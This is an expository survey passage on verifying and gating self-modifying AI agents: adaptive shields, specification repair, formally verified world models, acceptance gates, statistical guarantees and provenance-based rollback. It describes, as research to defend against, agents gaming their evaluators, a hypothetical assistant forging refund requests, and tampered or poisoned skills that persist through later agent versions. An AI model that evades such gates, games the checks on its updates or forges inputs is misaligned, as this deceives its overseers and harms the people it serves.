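A short list of candidates is a poor way to represent a quantity that could take any value. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a single result that covers all the values. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. When the driver commands an acceleration $u$, the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The control program uses upper and lower bounds on $\theta$ and $\varphi$, and the proof shows that the train is safe as long as these bounds are correct.

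Learning can only tighten the bounds. Feng and colleagues also require that a tighter bound never turns a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one, so learning can't leave the train in a state with no safe action.

Measurements contain random errors, so the bounds hold only with high probability. The designer sets a limit on the total probability of failure, such as one in a million, and allots part of it to each inference from data. Suppose the car's braking measurements average 4.5 m/s², their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the whole limit is allotted to one inference.

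| Independent readings | Braking rate the guard can rely on | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 m/s² | 94 m |
| 100 | 4.3 m/s² | 47 m |

A learner rewarded for speed could gain by taking many readings and using only the most favourable. Feng and colleagues prevent this by letting the learner base its weighting of readings only on the circumstances in which it took them, not on their values. The learner also can't reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

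The result still depends on the form of the equations and the size of the random errors. If brakes get weaker as they heat up, a hundred readings from cold brakes will produce a tight bound that is false on a long descent.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar division for worlds with a finite number of states. The designer fixes which states can follow which, and the agent learns how likely each transition is, updating its shield and its behaviour together. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), shields that learn their models can offer provable safety if there are formal guarantees that the models are accurate.

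### Repairing the rule

Some wrong assumptions can't be fixed by adjusting a number. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) presents a shield that can rewrite its own rules. The rules are written in GR(1), a logical format for stating that the system will satisfy certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include starting conditions, limits on each step, and goals that must be met again and again.

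In their first test, a learner controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and must stay off after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield has no permitted action. The repair works as follows:

1. A checker detects the false assumption and pauses the agent.
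2. Inductive logic programming, the rule-learning method described earlier, weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened.
3. A second program checks whether the agent can still satisfy all its guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, this program finds a way for the environment to force a failure. The learner uses this example to weaken the guarantees, repeating the process until they are achievable, and the program computes a shield for them.

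For the mine, the repair drops the assumption and changes the first guarantee to "run the pump after high water unless there is methane".

The second test used *Seaquest*, the submarine game that Alshiekh and colleagues had used for their shield. The original specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per time step underwater. In the test, oxygen began to fall by two units per step once it reached 48 out of 64.

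| Test | Controller | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Fixed controller from the original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Mine | Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Mine | Learner with a static shield that allows any action when the rules conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Mine | Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |
| *Seaquest* | Learner with a static shield | 0% | 0 |
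| *Seaquest* | Learner with a shield that someone repaired in advance | 100% | 75.6 |
| *Seaquest* | Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | 58.8 |

The adaptive shield did much better than the static ones, and in the mine it let the learner earn more than a fixed controller that followed the same repaired rules. Two methods trained the *Seaquest* agent to be safe without a shield. The agents they produced also never ran out of oxygen, but played so cautiously that they earned only about 20 points.

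For the mine, success means satisfying the repaired rules, which is reasonable because nothing could satisfy the original ones when water and methane occurred together. But the 100% doesn't mean the mine stayed dry, since the pump remains off while there is methane, however high the water gets. In *Seaquest*, the score covers only the oxygen rule. The repair kept that rule and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels.

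The *Seaquest* test also gave the shield plenty of time. A submarine that dives with 64 units of oxygen has been down for 16 steps when the level reaches 48. At the new rate of two units per step, it can surface in 16 steps using 32 units. Suppose the change came at 30 units, with the submarine 23 steps below the surface. The old shield would have allowed that depth, but surfacing would now take 46 units. The only achievable repair would be to weaken the oxygen rule.

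Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions allow what the checker observed and that the repaired guarantees are achievable. Their theorem doesn't ensure that any particular guarantee will survive, and it doesn't cover the moment when the assumption fails. A car on the road can't pause while software computes a new shield. They acknowledge that repair can be slow for large specifications.

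Some false assumptions never trigger a repair. In an extended version of the mine test, the agent must always eventually clear high water, which is possible only if methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps in a row. Even after a week of uninterrupted methane, the gas could still disappear the next day, so the checker can only issue a warning.

### Does a guard that learns need checking again?

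The three designs leave different parts of the guard open to learning.

| Design | Fixed while the agent runs | Open to learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | The safety property, and the original candidates with their proofs | Which candidates remain |
| Feng and colleagues | The safety property, the form of the equations and the proof | Bounds on unknown quantities |
| Georgescu and colleagues | The terms used in the rules, and the repair procedure | The assumptions and, if necessary, the guarantees |

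In Fulton and Platzer's and Feng and colleagues' designs, an owner doesn't have to recheck the guard when it learns, even if she has to recheck the agent when it does. When the guard discards a candidate or tightens a bound, the agent can do more. That would normally call for a new check, but the original proof already shows that every possible result of the guard's learning is safe. The owner may still need to recheck whether the original assumptions about the world remain true.

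If a guard needs a change that no earlier proof covers, the change can come with a new proof. We don't have to trust whatever wrote the proof, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. However, a checker can confirm only that the new control program is right for the new equations, so someone still has to compare the equations with the world.

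These replies don't work as well for a guard that can weaken its own goals. Suppose the shop's refund tool has two rules: pay every request in the mailbox, and never pay a refund that no customer asked for. The rules are compatible as long as only customers put requests in the mailbox. If the assistant learns to forge requests, and the tool can't tell them from real ones, the tool has to weaken one of the rules. Allowing unrequested refunds would be a logically valid repair, but a terrible one, because the shop would then pay out on forged requests.

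Georgescu and colleagues faced this choice in the mine example, where they could have weakened either rule about the pump. They kept the methane rule because they assumed that pumping in methane was highly dangerous, a judgement about the world that does not follow from the logic alone. Their shield records which assumptions and guarantees it changed in human-readable form, so an owner could insist on approving any weaker goal before the agent resumes. She could also forbid changes to certain rules, but then the shield could not repair some conflicts.

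### Learned world models for general agents

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for AI agents in general. Their proposed architecture has three parts besides the agent:

- a world model, which predicts how the agent's outputs will affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the agent meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not.

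The agent can be any kind of AI. For something as complicated as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI will have to build the world model too, either by learning it from data or by writing programs that people can inspect. The model can include a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting exactly what each person will do, and the verifier then has to show that the agent is safe across the whole range.

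The specification can stay fixed while the world model improves, so learning about the world need not change what counts as safe. But each proof applies to a particular world model, so a revised model may require a new proof. The specification is also hard to write. "Never exceed this speed" is easy to express in logic, but "never give harmful advice" is not, because "harmful" is vague and whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the people who receive it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss learning specifications from human preferences, but warn that the data may fit several specifications and that a learned specification is usually hard to interpret.

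Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the architecture only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather work directly on the particular threats people worry about. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules.

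A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws of everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The first point is weaker because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, you couldn't tell from even a perfect theory of physics whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could do great damage with an accurate model of one piece of software, while a proof of safety needs a model of every way the damage could happen.

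Another of their replies is that the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, an agent that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This keeps the guarantee from overstating safety, but it can also make the guarantee weak. With an error rate of one in a million and ten steps a second, the formula guarantees a 96% probability of safety over an hour and only 42% over a day. The actual risk may be much lower, since a wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

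For self-driving cars, they suggest monitoring those assumptions while the car drives. If one fails, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of core safety rules, using a model that assumes less about the surroundings. This is close to Simplex, but the switch responds to a failure of the model as well as to danger on the road.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes them as challenging to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the work because he expected rapidly improving general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

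The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before. He expects AI to do much more of the proving, and people to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs.

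## Testing an update before it is kept

An acceptance gate checks an agent's updates, much as a guard checks its actions. When the agent proposes a change to its memory, tools or instructions, the gate, which the agent cannot edit, decides whether to keep it. For example, the shop's assistant might propose the note "customers who get refunds leave better ratings". Before the note enters the memory file, the gate reruns the assistant on some old emails with the note in place and checks what it does.

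A gate is useful when nobody can write the rule a guard would enforce. The shop's owner may not be able to define a rude reply in advance, but she can compare the assistant's replies with and without the note. But a gate's tests cover only the cases it runs, while a guard's proof can cover every action.

### What a gate needs from the architecture

A gate can only work if the rest of the agent supplies four things:

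- a state that the gate can copy and replay, with a simulated mailbox and refund tool so that tests don't send real emails or pay real money;
- updates that the gate can apply one at a time, since a test of a completely rewritten memory file can't show which line did the damage;
- recorded cases, including successes as well as failures, with the agent's actions and not just its final score;
- a way to commit an update completely or not at all, and to restore the earlier state.

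*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists similar requirements for its own gate. Memory notes and saved tools meet these requirements fairly well, but weights meet them less well because one training run blends the effects of thousands of examples.

The agent must also be unable to change the gate. If the assistant could edit the recorded emails or the program that scores its replies, it could make any update pass. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the evaluator, the test data and the acceptance rule in a protected layer, and requires separate justification for any change to it.

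### A gate for rules that an agent writes itself

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for agents that write their own rules in plain text, without changing the model's weights. A monitor scores the agent after every turn. If the scores stall or drop, the agent receives a notice, looks at what went wrong and proposes a rule to prevent it.

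The gate then replays up to three recorded failures similar to the one that prompted the rule. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions paired with the measures on which the agent did well. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the score for case $i$ on measure $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $t$ be the measure that the rule is meant to improve. The gate keeps the rule if

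$$\begin{aligned}
&\Delta_{it} \ge 0.05 && \text{for at least one failure case } i, \text{ and}\\
&\Delta_{ij} > -0.05 && \text{for every replayed case } i \text{ and every measure } j.
\end{aligned}$$

A large gain can't make up for a loss. If a rule fixes the original failure completely but lowers one other score by 0.05, the gate rejects it.

Tayebati and colleagues ran this system with four models on four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. Replay rejected 383 rules, 172 because they didn't fix their target and 211 because they fixed it but damaged something else. Another 420 rules passed replay, so about a third of the rules that fixed their target (211 of 631) failed because of damage elsewhere. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept those 211 rules.

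Some of this damage may be due to chance, because the gate compares one new run with one recorded run and the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Sessions that went unusually well the first time will tend to go worse on a repeat, and failed sessions will tend to go better, with or without the new rule. Running each case again without the rule would separate this effect from damage caused by the rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

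The gate probably missed some damage too, because it replayed so few protected cases and did not select the ones most relevant to the rule. It also measured reliability, such as whether the agent completed its task and called its tools correctly, so a rule that made the shop's assistant include a customer's home address in an otherwise excellent reply could pass. The owner could add a privacy score to the gate, but the experiment didn't test one.

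The results also show how much a gate depends on replay. When replay is impossible, the system puts the rule into use and checks whether the same failure recurs in the next three sessions. This trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage the rule does elsewhere. Every rule on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, went through this trial because replay would have required rebuilding the whole test environment. The system rejected none of those rules.

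Agents with the full system scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that kept every proposed rule, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the gate. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Good rules that add up badly

A set of rules can do harm even if every rule has passed its own test. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a long series of tasks with everyday apps. It scored 0.017 above the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 below it in the last quarter. Over the same period, its average number of rules rose from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model. The data don't show which. This was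 the only statistically clear decline among the five runs tracked this way, and three of the others improved slightly.

The system's second check for this kind of problem replayed all the recorded cases with all the active rules in place, and failed the rule set if any score dropped by 0.05 or more. It missed the decline for several reasons. The recorded cases came from sessions with failures, while the decline was spread across ordinary tasks. The average loss was also well below 0.05. If the cause was crowding in the model's context, replaying an old case might not have recreated that crowding.

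Small permitted losses can also add up when a test compares each version only with the one before. Wei, Guan and colleagues show in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) that the limit on the total loss is then the sum of the tolerances. For 70 updates with a tolerance of 0.05 each, that limit is 3.5, which gives no protection because the scale only goes up to 1. The whole-set check avoids this problem for its recorded cases because it compares their new scores with their original scores rather than with the previous version's.

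Another remedy is to choose the whole set by its joint performance. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that writes short skills after each round of command-line tasks. With no gate, its success rate peaked in the third of five rounds and then lost most of its gain. Their gate first examines each skill alone:

1. a program checks its format;
2. the agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill;
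3. a language model looks for false, contradictory or unsafe advice.

The gate then builds a set from the skills that pass. It starts with none, repeatedly adds the skill that raises the joint score most, and stops when no remaining skill helps. With this gate, the agent reached a success rate of 72%, ten points above the ungated agent's best round, using about a fifth as many skills.

Shang and colleagues also tried deleting the harmful skills afterwards, but this recovered only 17% of the lost performance. The agent had already used those skills as reference material for later ones, which remained. This is a good reason to test skills before saving them. However, their gate reused the same 14 tasks in every round, so it could favour skills that happen to suit those tasks.

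### Updates that a score cannot tell apart

Suppose the shop's gate records whether the customer got an answer and how many steps the assistant took. With one proposed note, the assistant looks up the order and replies with the delivery date. With another, it takes the same number of steps but pastes in the whole order record, including the customer's address and phone number. The gate records the same result for both notes, so it must accept both or reject both.

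Duan and colleagues prove this in one line. Let $r(u)$ be everything the gate reads about an update $u$, and let $g$ be its decision rule. Then

$$r(u) = r(v) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).$$

Changing the threshold doesn't help, because both updates are always on the same side of it. The gate needs some other evidence.

Duan and colleagues tried every candidate program in six small simulated worlds. In four of the worlds, they found pairs of programs with identical readings but different safety. In one, an agent has to reach its destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four programs earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them displaced the sushi. Duan and colleagues also made 364 pairs of written notes for customer service agents, with the notes in each pair differing in one condition. The two notes earned identical scores in 168 pairs, and in 28 of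 those they differed in safety.

Their gate, DoppelVet, looks for such a pair on purpose:

1. Given a proposed update, it searches for an alternative with exactly the same readings but visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both from the same saved state.
3. It shows both records to a language model and asks whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, with the records in opposite orders, and averages the answers.
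4. It keeps the update, rejects it or abstains. Abstaining leaves the agent unchanged, and happens if there is no suitable alternative or if the verdict depends on the order.

Duan and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared DoppelVet with the same language model judging only the proposed update's record.

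| Judge | Small worlds, one record | Small worlds, comparison | Customer service, one record | Customer service, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.651 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Average of nine models | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

In the small worlds, the strongest models needed no comparison. Claude Opus 5 could nearly always spot the harm from a single record, so letting a strong judge see the agent's actions solves most of the problem there. Comparison helped weaker judges a great deal, and it helped every judge in customer service, where it is harder to tell which actions were avoidable.

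The wording of the question also mattered. When GPT-4.1 was shown both records in the small worlds, its AUC was 0.925 if asked to compare them but only 0.391 if asked for an absolute verdict on the proposed update.

The customer service scores are probably optimistic. The alternative in that test was always a run without any note, which the researchers had already checked for policy violations and found to have none. In ordinary use, the alternative might be just as harmful as the proposal, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one update to another doesn't show that either is safe. Their method chose the safer note in 17 of the 28 pairs that differed in safety, not far above chance. In 176 new conversations, the notes it selected led to 34 policy violations, compared with 40 for notes chosen by the original scores.

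The ten-generation test was more impressive. Duan and colleagues started with 464 programs in the small worlds and put each through ten rounds of proposed updates, with every round building on whatever the gate had kept. They switched off monitoring and rollback so that the result depended only on the gate.

| Gate | Accepted a harmful update | Less safe than at the start, at some point | Less safe at the end |
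|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores only | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One record at a time | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Several critics, modelled on Shang and colleagues' gate | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

DoppelVet reduced the number of programs that became less safe at some point from 141 to 2, while still accepting about 90% of the safe updates. But these worlds were small enough for it to search a complete list of programs for an alternative, and nobody has a complete list of the notes a shop assistant could write.

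Comparison also can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in the recorded cases. For example, a note might tell the assistant to trust any email that claims to come from the shop's bank. If no recorded email makes that claim, the assistant will behave the same with or without the note. The only remedy is to test on more cases or better chosen ones.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an update causes a failure in a share $p$ of cases. The probability that $n$ independent cases contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

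$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30.

| Cases with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row applies to Tayebati and colleagues' gate. Even if the gate picked its two protected cases at random and its scores had no noise, a rule could produce a clean result and still damage three quarters of what the agent used to do well.

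The cases also have to be independent examples of the agent's real work. Running the same email 100 times shows how much the assistant's reply to that email varies, but not how it handles other emails.

The problem gets worse when an agent proposes many updates. Suppose 100 proposed updates are all harmful, and the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. It will accept five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. To keep the chance of any mistake in the whole series below 5%, the owner can divide the allowance equally:

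$$\frac{5\%}{100} = 0.05\% \text{ for each update.}$$

The probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the probabilities for each update, even if the updates depend on one another.

Making the standard 100 times stricter requires only about 2.5 times as many tests. At the 5% level, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 cases with no failures. At the 0.05% level, it takes about 760, or about 76,000 for 100 updates, which would be a lot for a small developer.

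Those cases should also be new each time. If the assistant learns which emails it failed and revises its note to suit them, passing a second test on the same emails proves much less. Wei and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a fresh set of validation tasks in every round, drawn after the agent has finalized its candidates. Keeping the old test set secret isn't enough, because the agent learns something about it from each verdict.

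In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested agents built on small language models that edited their own instructions for answering school maths and science questions. The agents kept any edit that raised their score on the same 40 problems. Even when no real improvement was available, they accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of these showed no benefit in a larger test. The weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

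ZayxShawn's alternative works like a bet. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old version is right. The gate accepts the update once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight problems that only the new version gets right. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

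The gate can check the stake after every problem and stop as soon as the result is clear. It accepted almost no updates in the runs with no real improvement to find. But the 5% limit applies to each update separately. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would require the stake to reach 2,000, which takes at least 19 wins.

### Guarantees for a whole series of updates

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, builds this caution into the acceptance rule. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using a confidence bound to check whether a new policy meets a stated requirement. Suppose the shop's owner requires the assistant to handle at least 97% of emails safely, and a new version handles 490 out of 500 safely. Its measured rate is 98%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence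 range is only about 96.6%, so this kind of test would reject it.

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine extends the idea to an unlimited series of updates. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Since such proofs are so hard to find for learning systems, Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead. The owner chooses a total error allowance $\delta$, and one way to divide it is to give the $k$-th tested update

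$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many updates there are. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first update gets 2.5%, the tenth gets 0.045% and the hundredth gets 0.0005%. If each test is valid at its own level, the probability that the machine ever accepts an update that brings no improvement is at most 5%.

This guarantee means that some useful updates will be rejected. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a modest improvement, given up to 512 observations. It would do so 29% of the time at the ordinary 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth update. Even the best possible test with 512 observations would accept the improvement less than 15% of the time at that level.

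Cai and colleagues found a similar loss in an experiment with coding agents. The agents proposed 288 changes to their own software, and in later testing about a third of these appeared to meet the target for improvement. The gate tested each change on only 48 tasks and accepted two of the 288. An agent that has stopped improving may therefore still be proposing good changes that its gate can't confirm.

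"Improvement" means a higher score on whatever the owner chose to measure. If she chose customer satisfaction, the guarantee doesn't cover safety. If she chose the safety rate, the gate will reject a useful update that leaves safety unchanged, because it accepts only strict improvements. She could also accept updates that score the same or slightly worse, but then small losses could add up again. Wu and colleagues note that researchers who study approvals of medical software call this bio-creep.

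An update can also raise the average score while causing a rare disaster. If the scoring treats all mistakes alike, an update could prevent a hundred small mistakes, cause one catastrophic one, and still score better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

Guarantees of this kind weaken further when the agent's work changes. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gain that the gate guarantees for update $k$ if it accepts that update, and let $\eta_k$ be the amount by which the mix of tasks then shifts. For example, $\eta_k = 0.02$ if a new kind of email replaces 2% of the old mix. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

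$$\text{final performance} - \text{initial performance} \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{accepted}} \Delta_k - \sum_{\text{all steps}} \eta_k.$$

Suppose the gate accepts ten updates with a guaranteed gain of one percentage point each, and the mix shifts by 2% at every step. The theorem then guarantees only that performance has not fallen by more than ten points, so the earlier tests no longer prove that the assistant has improved, though it may well have.

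An owner seldom knows how large the shifts are, and the assistant may cause some of them. For example, if it becomes more generous with refunds, it may attract more dishonest claims. Cai and colleagues' correction for this requires the owner to limit the size of the effect before deploying the update. Starting a new error allowance every month wouldn't solve the problem either, because the test cases would still have to represent the new month's work.

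### Other acceptance standards

Many self-improving systems use a simpler gate based only on a benchmark score. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves coding agents that modify themselves and, as ZayxShawn describes it, keeps variants according to their benchmark performance. Unlike Tayebati and colleagues' gate, it has no separate rule to protect cases that already worked. A variant can therefore lose an old ability and still be kept if it gains enough elsewhere, and the score doesn't distinguish between variants that perform equally well overall but behave differently.

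Tayebati and colleagues' agents learn during use, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine searches offline, so people can test its winning agent separately before relying on it. ZayxShawn notes that the developers of such systems themselves list gaming of the objective as an open problem.

The Kicker Research Team (2026), in *Safe Personal RSI*, built a gate that measures safety directly. The gate tests changes to the instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant, for problems such as unauthorised disclosure and misleading reports of what the assistant has done. In one test case, an email claims that a patient must forward a medical summary to get reimbursed, but the owner never approved forwarding it.

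The gate runs the old and new instructions at least five times each. It accepts the new ones only if every run finishes, the measured risk in each category is at most 0.1 and no higher than before, and the assistant meets a standard for usefulness. A confirmed case of unauthorised disclosure blocks the update even if a later repair seems to fix it.

In the main experiment, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for loss of usefulness. All the attempts started from two edits that the researchers had deliberately made risky, so this rejection rate isn't typical. Without the gate, one edit would have raised violations with Qwen3-14B from 21 in 140 attack runs to 39, and the other would have raised them to 55.

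In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, a repaired update passed the gate, and the agent then committed no violations in 84 attack runs, compared with 9 before the repair. If the runs were independent, a true violation rate of up to about 3.5% would still be plausible. But they were three runs each of 28 attacks, and with only 28 independent cases the figure would be about 10%. *Safe Personal RSI* states that the gate provides no statistical safety guarantee. A broad rule about the owner's authority, handwritten by the researchers, did as well as the repair, so an owner who already knows the right rule may be better off writing it down.

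A gate can also check old guarantees each time a system gains a new ability. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, writes the tests for each new feature before the feature itself and reruns all earlier tests at every release. One permanent requirement is that the system takes no action without a single-use token from a central control program. A checker confirmed this in all 291 reachable states of a small model of the system. Over six further releases, the main safety requirements stayed the same while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests.

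This evidence comes from one author's tests of his own system, and the exhaustive check covers the small model rather than all of the running code. The requirement also concerns only how the system authorises an action, so the system can satisfy it and still pay a bad refund that the control program has approved.

Soni also tests the checker by giving it deliberately broken models. In one of these, an action could bypass the control program, and the checker found a way to do this in four steps. If a later change made the checker approve everything, these tests would fail. The shop's owner could do the same by occasionally submitting a note such as "refund everyone" and checking that her gate rejects it.

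Soni's system automatically applies changes that make its own policy stricter, but a person has to approve any change that makes it looser. This resembles Gordon's result that removing behaviour from a verified plan preserves its properties. The same caution about dead ends applies, because a refund policy can become so strict that customers never get the money they are owed.

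## Records, approval and rollback

An update can pass the shop's checks and prove to be a mistake months later. By then the assistant may have built other things on it, and the owner has to find them before she can undo the mistake.

### How one refund becomes a workflow step

Suppose the assistant refunds a customer who complains that a parcel never came, and the customer leaves a five-star rating. The harness saves a record of the case. The assistant later uses the record to add a lesson to its memory file that it should refund missing parcels at once because customers like it. It then writes a skill, a small program that finds the order and pays the refund in one step. Finally, an automatic search for better workflows makes this skill the first step in handling every parcel complaint, before the step that checks the courier's tracking page.

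Two months later, the courier proves that the parcel arrived. The owner deletes the record, but the lesson, the skill and the workflow step all stay active. None of them mentions the customer, so searching for the customer's name won't find them.

The original case also gained power at each stage. The record only described an event, but the lesson influences the model's decisions, the skill can pay out money, and the workflow runs the skill whether or not the model would have chosen it. In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues call this kind of change a promotion. In their view, every change to an agent's stored state has to preserve safety, because harmless material can become unsafe when it lasts longer, applies more widely or gains authority. They would allow a promotion only if someone has authorised the material's new role, the agent has kept any evidence against it, and people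 can still trace the material to its source.

To undo or retest an update, the owner needs to know where it came from, what evidence supported it, what it newly allowed the assistant to do, and what the assistant later built from it.

| Update | Made from | Evidence for it | What it newly allows | Used to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | The refund record | One five-star rating | Advice on similar complaints | The skill |
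| Skill | The lesson | It ran correctly on three old emails | Paying a refund in one step | The workflow step |
| Workflow step | The skill | Higher average ratings on 50 old emails | Paying before anyone checks the tracking page | Nothing yet |

The evidence column lists only one case in support of the lesson, so she should delete the lesson along with the record. If twenty other cases supported it, she might keep it.

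When a model summarises, it can easily leave out what the agent is allowed to do. Chen and colleagues describe AuthMem-Bench, a test that uses pairs of histories with the same claim but different rules on whether the agent may act on it. Summaries could keep the claim and drop the restriction. In one setup, labelling each memory with what its source had authorised cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

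### Lessons that outlast their source

In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues tested skills that an agent had built from tampered records. The harness selected a policy-breaking skill in 10 of 25 tasks before they deleted the records, and in 8 afterwards. The experiment was small and measured the selection of bad skills rather than actual harm, but it shows that the skills no longer depended on the records.

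Agents can also copy a bad skill into new ones. *EVOMAL* (2026) removed the original bad skills after the first round and let several coding agents continue. The share of tasks in which the agent wrote another bad skill rose to 68% with one model and fell to zero with two others. The difference came largely from whether the agents could still retrieve the copies they had written, which depends on how the harness manages its skill library as well as on the model.

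Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an unsafe instruction that a system adopted because of a flawed test. Roesner and Kohno gave a self-improving system tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. The system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tests.

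Deleted information survives in a similar way. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a secret code, had the harness summarise its records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. A single question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, but never from agents that had not received it. This is unsurprising, because the summary was a word-for-word copy. In another test, only the separate parts of the code and a public rule for combining them survived, and three models still reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero in the settings where the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record.

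### Tracing what to retest

A dependency record makes this kind of clean-up possible. Write $u \to v$ if the agent used item $u$ to make item $v$. If $F$ is the set of items that have turned out to be wrong, the affected set is

$$C(F) = F \text{ and everything reachable from } F \text{ along the arrows.}$$

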